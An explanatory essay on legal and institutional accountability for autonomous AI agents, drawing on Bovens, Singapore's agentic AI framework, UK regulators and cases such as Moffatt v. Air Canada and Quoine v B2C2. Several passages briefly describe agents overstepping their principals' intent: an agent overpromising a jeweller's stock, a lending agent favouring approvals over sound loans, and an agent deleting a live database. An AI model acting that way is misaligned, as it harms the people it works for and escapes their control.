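# Whether institutions can remain accountable for outcomes produced by autonomous AI systems

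## What accountability means, and what changes when AI acts

Institutions have long used software to inform their decisions. A bank's computer scores a loan applicant, for example, and a person reads the score and acts on it. An AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction, can send the payment, file the document or close the case itself. Banks, law firms, courts and public agencies are starting to use such agents. When an institution's act turns out badly, people expect someone to answer for it, but when no employee performed the act, it is no longer obvious who that would be. The answer depends largely on what accountability involves.

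### An actor, a forum and consequences

In loose use, "accountability" means little more than good behaviour. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, set out a strict meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

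An arrangement that lacks any of these elements is weaker than accountability. A company that publishes reports only when it chooses is under no obligation, and an official who reports to a body with no right to question him faces no debate. Scholars disagree about the last element, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the softer word "consequences" because an ombudsman often has no power to fine anyone but still gets people redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition applies equally to a bank that answers to its regulator.

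Accountability is easily confused with four other ideas, and a single loan can show the differences. Suppose a bank lends £8,000 to a man who has lied about his income.

- Responsibility means being the proper object of blame or praise. If the loan officer spotted the lie and signed anyway, she is to blame, even if the man repays every penny and nobody ever asks her about it.
- Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to pay a penalty. If a statute makes the bank refund its fees on any such loan regardless of fault, the bank owes the money although nobody did wrong and nobody has to explain anything.
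- Transparency is openness. The bank might publish its default rates every quarter while no outside body has any right to question them.
- Control is power over conduct. The head of credit can cap what the officer lends, or order her to stop, without once asking for her reasons.
- Accountability is present when a regulator summons the bank, hears that the forged payslips would have fooled any careful lender, and closes the file. Nobody was to blame, the bank pays nothing, the hearing was private, and the regulator had no say in whether to lend.

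The line between accountability and control is the least clear of these distinctions. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, because people who expect to explain themselves later behave differently now. He distinguishes it from steering by orders, incentives and rules, where nobody has to justify anything to a forum. Responsibility is also closely related to accountability. In a companion article, *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, Bovens (2007) notes that Dutch has separate words for responsibility (*verantwoordelijkheid*) and accountability (*verantwoording*), and that both derive from the verb "to answer".

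### One loan, two versions

A bank might use software to handle a loan application in one of two ways. In the first, a program scores the applicant and recommends approval, a loan officer reads the file and signs, and the payments team releases the money the next morning. In the second, an AI agent fetches the applicant's bank statements, queries a credit agency, sets the interest rate, issues the agreement and pays out the loan, all within minutes. Even if the score is the same in both, the second process lacks four things that the first has.

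- The signature. A named employee used to adopt the recommendation as her own, so a forum knew whom to call. The nearest equivalent now is whoever switched the agent on, perhaps months earlier and without having heard of this applicant.
- The pause before effect. The night between approval and payment gave somebody time to look at the payslips again. In Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, this is the distinctive problem with agents: by the time a person sees the result, the moment for stepping in may have passed.
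- The chance to reverse. A bank can withdraw a recommendation at no cost. Once it has paid out, it has a binding contract, and the borrower may have spent the money.
- A single identifiable decision. The agent made a run of small choices about which records to fetch, how to weigh them, what rate to set and when to pay. A regulator who asks why the bank approved the loan has no one moment to point to.

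*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), calls that last effect "bundling". The DRCF brings together the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. Its example is a shopping agent that gathers personal data, compares products, accepts terms, pays and passes data to third parties, while the customer experiences none of these as a separate decision. The paper also names offering credit as an automated decision that can trigger data-protection rules requiring meaningful human involvement, so a British bank could not just adopt the second version and leave out the officer.

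The comparison makes the first version look better than it was. A signature proves little if the signer never looked at what she was signing. Stanford Law School cites the American health insurer Cigna, whose claim-review system reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. An AI agent can log every step, which most loan officers don't do. The older arrangement guaranteed only that a person could have decided otherwise at some point, and that a forum could ask what she did with that chance.

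Institutions already run systems on both sides of this line. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes one of each. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, an AI system reads clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. It cannot start work on its own, and human reviewers validate the memo and make every decision that follows. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, lets an agent run its monthly payroll, including the bank transfer. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director still makes a decision,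 but does so before the run, by setting general terms for payments that the director will not review one by one.

### How much the software does alone

There are many degrees of autonomy between a scoring program and a payroll agent. The DRCF regulators set out five levels, given here with added examples from lending.

| Level | What the system does | In lending, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to one request at a time, without initiative, memory or outside actions | Summarises an applicant's bank statements |
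| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes the next move, but leaves execution to a person | Recommends approval at a given rate |
| Operator | Runs a limited workflow from start to finish once a person authorises it | Checks, approves and pays loans up to a set amount |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Finds customers who may want credit and makes offers, asking first about large ones |
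| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Runs the lending budget and revises its own criteria |

AI moves from recommending to acting between the assistant and operator levels. In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at those two levels and called the top two largely theoretical. That judgement may already be dated. Two months later IMDA described a blockchain company, Stability Solutions, whose 26 agents sound much like collaborators. They run around the clock across almost every function of the business, resolving network problems and warning the engineers when an upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign.

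A single scale also combines two properties that IMDA separates. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, given its tools and permissions, and its autonomy is how freely it decides how to reach a goal. A payroll agent that follows a fixed script has almost no autonomy but can still send money to the wrong people, while a research agent may plan its own work but only be able to read files. A larger action-space means more outcomes that someone may have to answer for, and more autonomy makes each of them harder to explain.

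### Who stands behind the agent

The bank is rarely the only party involved. IMDA describes a chain that starts with the developer of the underlying model and continues through companies that supply platforms, tools and finished agent systems. Next come the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes, and the end user. For the loan, the chain could include an AI laboratory, a cloud company, a credit-data service, a software vendor, the bank and the applicant. Harm can also reach people outside the chain. If a fraudster borrows in a stranger's name, the stranger has no contract with anyone in the chain and may first hear of the loan from a debt collector. Affected third parties like this one need a forum most, even though they have the least information to bring to it.

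Long chains produce what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens discussed the problem in public administration, where many officials handle a policy and those who wrote it have often left before it fails. The DRCF regulators see the same problem among model providers, system providers and deployers. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to cope. It can call to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for his or her own part.

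Holding the organisation accountable looks like the most promising approach for AI agents, because the forum need not work out which official met which test of fault. Regulators have taken this approach. The DRCF members hold that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law, and IMDA holds deployers, and the people who oversee agents, accountable for what the agents do. This approach works only if the law attributes the agent's act to the bank. Individual accountability looks less promising. Bovens thought it morally the most adequate of the four because it judges people by what they contributed, but an agent can do harm when no person's contribution amounts to a fault, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

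Deployers also face many forums at once. The DRCF paper describes a retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, arranges refunds and offers store credit. That assistant could involve all four regulators, each with its own questions and idea of proper conduct.

### Three principles

Advice on how to keep agents answerable has converged on three principles:

1. Clear permissions. The institution sets defined and enforceable limits on what an agent may do, for whom, up to what amount and for how long.
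2. A human in the loop. A person must approve an action before it takes effect.
3. Trust before autonomy. Supervision loosens step by step, as evidence of reliable performance builds up.

These principles appear in very different sources. In a *Newsweek* opinion piece, *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, Voloshin (2026) argues for narrow permissions and human approval. He imagines a small jeweller who tells an agent to "increase visibility" and finds that it has promised large retailers more stock than she can make. Every step fits the instruction, but the result is against her interests. The World Economic Forum's *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents* (2026) comes close to all three principles, with clear limits on what an agent can do, an easy way for people to override it, and a period of observation before autonomy grows. In comments to the Financial Stability Board,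 an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorganChase listed practices for governing agents, including delegated authority, the least access a task requires, escalation of riskier actions, validation and human override.

Singapore has worked out the principles in the most detail. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced the first version of its governance framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance and has four pillars.

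IMDA covers permissions under "Assess and bound the risks upfront." It recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The agent's authority should be narrow and temporary, and the agent should not be able to pass it to another agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves.

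Under the second pillar, "Make humans meaningfully accountable", IMDA wants a human to approve actions at significant checkpoints, above all before irreversible ones such as payments. It does not ask for approval at every step, because continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. Dayos, a software company, made a similar compromise in its own IT support. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes fixes for an engineer to approve in another 30%, and does not touch the remaining 10%.

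Trust before autonomy falls mainly under "Implement technical controls and processes", which covers testing before deployment and gradual release afterwards. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its own staff AI coding agents for use on low-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. Developers in other agencies are next to get them, followed by outside contractors.

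The fourth pillar, "Enable end-user responsibility", has no counterpart among the three principles. Under this pillar, organisations should train the employees who work with agents, and tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Of the four pillars, it comes closest to giving people outside the institution a way to start asking questions, though providing a contact falls short of providing a forum.

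All three principles operate before or during the act. In Bovens's terms they are forms of control, and a bank could adopt all of them without owing anybody an explanation. They help accountability only indirectly. A written permission can show a regulator who authorised what, an approval links a decision to a named person, and a test record helps the bank answer when a court asks why it trusted the agent with money.

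Whether that is enough depends on whether each part of the definition still holds when software performs the institution's act. The forum must be able to identify an actor. The institution must be able to explain conduct that none of its employees chose, and to answer follow-up questions about it. The forum needs a standard to judge by, and must settle whether it is judging the agent's act or the earlier decision to deploy the agent. Consequences must fall on someone who can change what happens next. Volume makes all of this harder, because automating another act takes almost no extra effort, while explaining it properly still takes someone's attention. As a test, Stanford Law School proposes asking which of the institution's means of explaining, stopping and correcting the system would also grow if its use grew a hundredfold. A bank must account for every loan its agent makes, but a bank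 that can do this for one loan may be unable to do it for ten thousand.

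## How the law attributes an AI system's acts to an institution

Software is not a legal person in England, the United States, Canada or Singapore. An AI agent therefore cannot be summoned to court, own money, owe anyone a duty or break a promise of its own. Anyone who wants redress for what an agent did must find a person or company to sue, and a legal reason why that defendant should be liable.

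The law sometimes treats an AI agent's act as the institution's own, and the institution is then liable however careful it was. In other cases the claimant has to prove that people at the institution did something wrong themselves, such as choosing a poor system or ignoring its errors, so a careful institution can avoid liability. Much of the law on AI agents depends on which approach applies.

### Contracts that no person read

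Contract law treats software's acts as its user's more readily than other areas of law do. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets two computer programs form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law (2006) calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", like a pen or a fax machine. A loan agreement issued by a bank's AI agent therefore binds the bank, even if no officer read the terms.

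Common-law courts will usually undo a contract if one side makes a mistake about the terms and the other side knows it. But when two programs make a contract on absurd terms, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to quote prices on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data, and the exchange ran short of orders. B2C2's program then quoted a fallback price its programmer had set for such an event, ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software was closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether for them at that price. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach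 of contract.

Four of the five judges sided with B2C2 on the contract claim. Because the programs were deterministic, meaning that they did only what their authors had written, the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades. To undo the trades, Quoine had to show that the programmer expected the fallback price to attract only buyers who were making a mistake, and he had no such expectation. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

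The majority's test is poorly suited to AI agents. Suppose a bank's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers a loan at 0.7% instead of 7%, and a borrower's own AI agent accepts. The developer of the borrower's agent does not know about the loan, so a court that looked only to the developer's knowledge would hold the bank to the rate. Mance's test would release the bank, because any borrower who looked at the offer would notice the mistake. His test is also easier to apply, because a court does not have to reconstruct what a developer was thinking months earlier. The Law Commission of England and Wales treats the mental element as a separate topic in *AI and the Law* (2025).

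### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

The best-known case about an institution's own chatbot involved much less money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to a page linked in the reply, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

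In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued in effect that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

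Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not that a company is always liable for what its chatbot says. He did not need to decide how much care would have been enough, and the case might have been harder if the airline had presented extensive test results. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

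Few disputes about AI have reached the English courts. The most detailed account of how they would probably decide one comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Six barristers drafted its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published in July 2026, with help from eight other experts. The statement is not binding, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who sat on the expert group. The statement covers unintended harm under English private law, but not contract formation, data protection or the use of AI by public authorities.

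The taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with losses caused by AI systems. If the parties have a contract, it will usually settle who bears the loss. Otherwise, the main route is a negligence claim, in which the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and so caused a foreseeable loss.

A professional who uses AI owes the same duty of care as one who does not. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient this duty whether or not software helps to read the scan. The duty is less certain further up the supply chain. The company that built the scan-reading tool may owe a duty if it should have known the tool's errors would be hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model underlying the tool probably owes no duty for uses it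 could not foresee.

The standard of reasonable care depends on the profession and the task, and changes as practice changes. The taskforce thought a professional would probably be negligent for failing to check that a system suits the job, or for failing to oversee its output. Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. If a system reliably finds tumours that people miss, a radiologist who declines to use it may have to justify that choice. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that expecting professionals to use AI is in tension with the demand for human oversight, particularly where the system is more accurate than the clinician overseeing it.

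### The clerk and the agent

Employees cause most of the harm that institutions do. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The taskforce found that this rule does not extend to AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce reasoned that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no liability that the law could attribute to an institution.

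This technical point can decide who pays. Suppose an engineer at a lift maintenance company reports a worn brake, but an office clerk misreads the report and closes the job. The lift drops and a visitor breaks her leg. She has to prove only that the clerk was careless at work. The company pays even if it trained him well and never had reason to doubt him.

Suppose that an AI agent reads the engineers' reports and makes the same mistake. The visitor must prove that the company itself or one of its employees was negligent. The company replies that it bought the agent from an established supplier, tested it on two thousand old reports before relying on it, and has an engineer check a sample of closed jobs every week. If the court accepts that as reasonable care, her claim against the company fails. She might sue the supplier instead, but she would have to prove negligence there too, because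 the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for defective products, generally does not cover software on its own.

The difference is probably smaller today than the example suggests. A court might well decide that no reasonable lift company would let software close a safety job before an engineer had looked at it. If a careless employee was supervising the agent, vicarious liability still applies through that employee. But both arguments depend on people being involved, or on a general expectation that they should be. If most lift companies come to run such agents unattended and the agents rarely err, courts may come to see this as reasonable, and the visitor's claim would weaken as the practice spread.

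The taskforce identified one important exception, which it added after public consultation. The holder of a non-delegable duty stays liable even when it hands the task to somebody else. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable for any negligence by the contractors, even if it had chosen them carefully. The authority had taken charge of a vulnerable child who had no say in how it met its obligations, and teaching her was part of what it had undertaken to do.

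The taskforce applied the same idea to a hospital. If an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys a diagnostic tool and a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. In what Clyde & Co calls the more difficult scenario, a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong. The clinician can argue that there was no breach of duty, but under the taskforce's approach the trust has much less room to do so.

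Employers also owe their staff a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. For example, an AI agent that routes forklift trucks in a warehouse might send two of them into the same aisle, causing a collision that injures a warehouse worker and a visiting courier. The worker could rely on the employer's non-delegable duty, but the courier, who works for someone else, would normally have to prove negligence.

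The exception is narrow for two reasons. First, non-delegable duties are rare, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech old law part 2*. They arise in places such as schools, prisons and care homes, and an ordinary customer or bystander can seldom claim one. Second, the contractors in *Woodland* had to have been negligent, whereas an AI tool can go wrong even when its supplier and the hospital both took care. A court would then have to decide whether the hospital owes its patient careful work or correct results. The taskforce's example points towards correct results, but no English court has had to decide the question.

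The taskforce was describing the law, not assessing whether it should distinguish between a clerk and an AI agent. The usual justifications for vicarious liability are that the employer profits from the work, creates the risk and is in the best position to reduce it. These seem to apply equally well to a company that replaces the clerk with software. However, the law has never made companies liable without fault for every hidden defect in their equipment, and it still treats an AI agent as equipment.

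### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant who proves negligence must also prove that it caused the loss. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's mistake. That question can be hard to answer when an AI agent is involved, because the court must work out what the system would have done with better instructions or closer supervision, and nobody may know why it acted as it did.

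The taskforce thought that judges have enough ways to deal with the problem. If evidence is missing because the defendant failed to keep it, a court can read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically, as courts already do in other cases. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the same approach could apply if a developer should have recorded certain inputs and did not. Experts can also run experiments, such as giving the system different inputs or guardrails and comparing the results.

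Two further doctrines relax the test. One comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers had breathed asbestos dust at several employers and no one could prove scientifically whose dust had caused the disease. The House of Lords allowed them to succeed by proving that an employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied that ruling outside personal injury, so a customer who lost money could not count on it. The other doctrine, material contribution to damage, deals with harm that several wrongdoers produce together. In the taskforce's example, two waste plants, one with human staff and the other with an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution past a threshold. Each has contributed materially to the damage, so neither can avoid liability by blaming the other. The doctrine should help where several companies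 in a supply chain were each at fault, but not where the claimant cannot show that anyone was.

A defendant might also argue that the AI agent's own choice broke the causal link between the defendant's mistake and the harm. The taskforce compared an autonomous AI with a child. A person who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous usually stays liable for what the child does with it, even if the child acts deliberately. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only the link between a fault and the harm, so the claimant must still identify a fault by the defendant.

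The summaries disagree about how greater autonomy affects developers' liability, or at least they stress different parts of the statement. Pinsent Masons reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Foreseeability probably explains the difference. When no user is making the choices, the developer is the obvious defendant. But the harder it was to predict what the system would do, the easier it is for the developer to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

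### Statutes that apply whoever does the work

Many statutes place a duty on the business itself, so it makes no difference whether an employee or an AI agent fails to meet it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes this view of consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. Penalties can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, although the consumer law behind it is.

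The CMA's comparison of an AI agent with an employee is compatible with the taskforce's position, because the CMA is discussing statutory duties and the taskforce is discussing negligence. A trader that misleads customers breaches its own statutory duty, and the regulator need not find an employee at fault. The visitor injured in the lift has no such statute to rely on. A company can therefore be answerable to a regulator for its AI agent exactly as it would be for an employee, and still defeat a negligence claim over the same kind of error.

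The other regulators in the DRCF share the CMA's position on autonomy. Richard Nevinson of the Information Commission's Office, which enforces data protection law, repeated it in an October 2026 announcement about AI developers. Neely (2026) adds in *AI agents*, a commentary on the announcement, that the Office also acknowledged technical difficulties in applying data protection law to how developers train large models, and raised them with the government.

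On 30 October all four DRCF regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. On 16 November they sent ministers a letter (DRCF, 2026) that included their expectations of firms that bring such agents to market. Personal agents complicate attribution because the agent that errs may belong to the customer. When a shopper's agent orders the wrong boiler, the retailer has done nothing wrong, and any complaint is more likely to be against the company that supplied the agent.

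In the United States, the main test of a statute of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen candidates. All of them rejected him, one in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination. Workday replied that it was only a software supplier.

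In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday go ahead. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She added that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could gut the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

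Under the 2024 *Mobley* ruling, a supplier that takes over an employer's decisions can be liable alongside the employer, which gives claimants an additional defendant. The "agent" in the case is the supplier company, and its software is not an agent in the legal sense. *Governance & Regulation*, a chapter in an online survey of AI agents, goes a little further than the ruling when it treats the case as a sign that courts may hold deployers responsible as principals.

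California has addressed Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Act covers the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that used it. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A Californian lift company whose agent was involved in an accident, for example, could still argue that it had been careful.

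### What agency law can offer

Because these systems are called agents, the law of agency seems an obvious source of rules for them. It governs people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and company directors, and its rules on when their acts bind the person they act for, the principal, have developed over centuries. *Governing AI Agents* (2024), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, makes the most systematic case for drawing on agency law. The *Notre Dame Law Review* published the article in 2026.

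Kolt begins with the problems that arise whenever one party acts for another. The agent knows things the principal does not, it has discretion because no instruction covers every case, and it may not be loyal. An AI lending agent raises all three problems. The bank cannot see everything that went into a decision, it must leave some judgement to the system, and the system may pursue approvals or speed at the expense of sound loans.

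Kolt then argues that the usual remedies may not work. Principals control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. An AI agent has no salary to lose and no assets for a creditor to seize, so incentives and enforcement give principals little control over it. Monitoring is difficult when the agent's decisions are uninterpretable and too fast and numerous for anyone to follow. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to support three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means taking account of people other than the user, and visibility means outsiders can tell which agents are operating and what they are doing.

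So Kolt uses agency law mostly to identify what can go wrong, and is much less confident that its existing rules can put it right. There is also a formal obstacle, because the common law requires an agent to be a person, and the American restatement classes programs as instruments. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, points out that an AI agent has "shadow principals" behind it besides the user it is supposed to serve, and that present agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with them. Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it.

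Under agency law, a human agent can bind a principal who has led outsiders to believe that the agent had authority, even if the agent had none. The taskforce's rule for chatbots is very similar, in that a company will probably be liable for a chatbot's false statement if the company presented the chatbot as communicating with its authority. A court can apply this rule without deciding whether the chatbot is an agent, because the rule depends on how the company behaved and what the customer reasonably believed. Fraud is harder to attribute to a company, because deceit requires a human being who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. According to A&O Shearman, nobody needs to have reviewed the particular message, but people must have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's aims or putting it to use.

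### Passing the loss along

Institutions try to shift liability by contract before a court allocates it. A hospital that has to compensate a patient can seek a contribution from the AI tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, or rely on an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover such losses. How much it recovers depends on the contract it signed. If the patient wins £2 million and the hospital has agreed to cap the developer's liability at £100,000, the hospital will probably bear most of the loss.

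A&O Shearman describes companies that build applications on other firms' models as a "squeezed middle". Their customers want promises about performance, but the model developers may refuse to give them any. A deployer in the same position bears any liability it cannot pass on to its suppliers. Its own claim can also be reduced for contributory negligence if it ignored the supplier's warnings or kept running the system after errors appeared.

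Institutions rely on disclaimers in their dealings with the public. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise companies to make clear that a chatbot is AI-powered, that it may be wrong and that its views are not those of the company. Under the taskforce's approach, a company that clearly labels output as AI-generated and unreviewed is less likely to count as the maker of the statement, though it may still be making an implied promise about how it developed and tested the tool. Disclaimers also undermine customer-service chatbots, which are of little use if customers cannot rely on them. Air Canada referred the tribunal to the terms of its tariff but never produced the relevant part, so *Moffatt* does not settle how far well-drafted terms would have protected it.

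English law does not let a business use a contract term to exclude liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes, and a contract between a deployer and its supplier cannot take away the rights of a bystander who never signed it. Contract terms mostly determine which company bears the loss after the claimant has won. That company will often be an insurer, and Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI" exposure, where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from decisions made with AI.

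## Whether anyone is responsible when nobody was at fault

The visitor injured in the lift may lose her claim because the maintenance company took reasonable care. If the supplier of the AI agent was careful too, negligence law leaves her to bear the loss. Some philosophers argue that in such cases nobody is morally responsible for the harm either. A regulator could still summon the company to explain the accident, but there would be nobody to blame. As AI agents take over more of an institution's work, a growing share of its mistakes could be of this kind.

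### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of the argument comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Nobody can predict or control what a learning machine does well enough to meet that condition.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

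Matthias supports the first premise with the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm hides the ground, her signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame her, and society bears the loss. With ordinary machines, someone usually has control. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

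For the second premise, Matthias imagines that the vehicle can learn. It photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard the crossing was, and steers by those records. When it falls into another hole, the technician can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias makes the same point about a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

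Matthias doubts that better engineering would restore control. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Human experts can't check everything either, because people use these machines where experts are unavailable or too slow. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face what he calls a responsibility gap.

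Today's AI agents only partly fit Matthias's description of machines that change their own rules as they work. The model behind a bank's lending agent, for example, usually stays the same between updates, so the bank can test the version it will use. But the bank cannot test every combination of documents, tools and instructions that the agent will be given, so some of the agent's behaviour will still surprise it.

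### Four different gaps

Matthias's argument is about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people want other things from a responsible person as well, and that AI can put each of them at risk. They distinguish four gaps:

- Culpability. Nobody deserves blame for the harm. A partly automated car crashes because of the way its driver, its software and data from other cars interacted, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
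- Moral accountability. People cannot explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system cannot tell her patient why it found cancer.
- Public accountability. Officials cannot explain their decisions to a public forum. When a benefits agency automates its work, discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies that answer to no voter.
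- Active responsibility. People fail to see or fulfil their duty to prevent harm in the first place. A technology manager sincerely believes that she benefits the public by making life more convenient, and that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern.

The third gap concerns accountability, for which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use Bovens's definition. Closing one gap can leave the others open. A hospital can automatically compensate patients for wrong diagnoses without helping the doctor explain them. A bank with a complete log of a loan might be able to explain a bad outcome even though nobody was to blame for it.

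Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap predates learning machines. The problem of many hands already produced it in companies and bureaucracies, and AI makes it worse by adding contributors whose combined effect is harder to predict.

### Whether the harm was unforeseeable

The second premise is easier to attack. Anyone who deploys an AI agent today knows that it may do something unexpected. The philosopher Christian List, writing about AI and group agency in 2021, argued that unpredictability alone does not excuse the people who make and operate a system. IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records the debates of a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Several of them similarly thought that people who build or use agents have foreseen and accepted the risk of surprises, particularly since someone chose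 how much autonomy to allow.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) add in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" tends to hide human choices. If an agent deletes a company's live database, someone designed its training, someone gave it permission to delete things, and someone approved its use.

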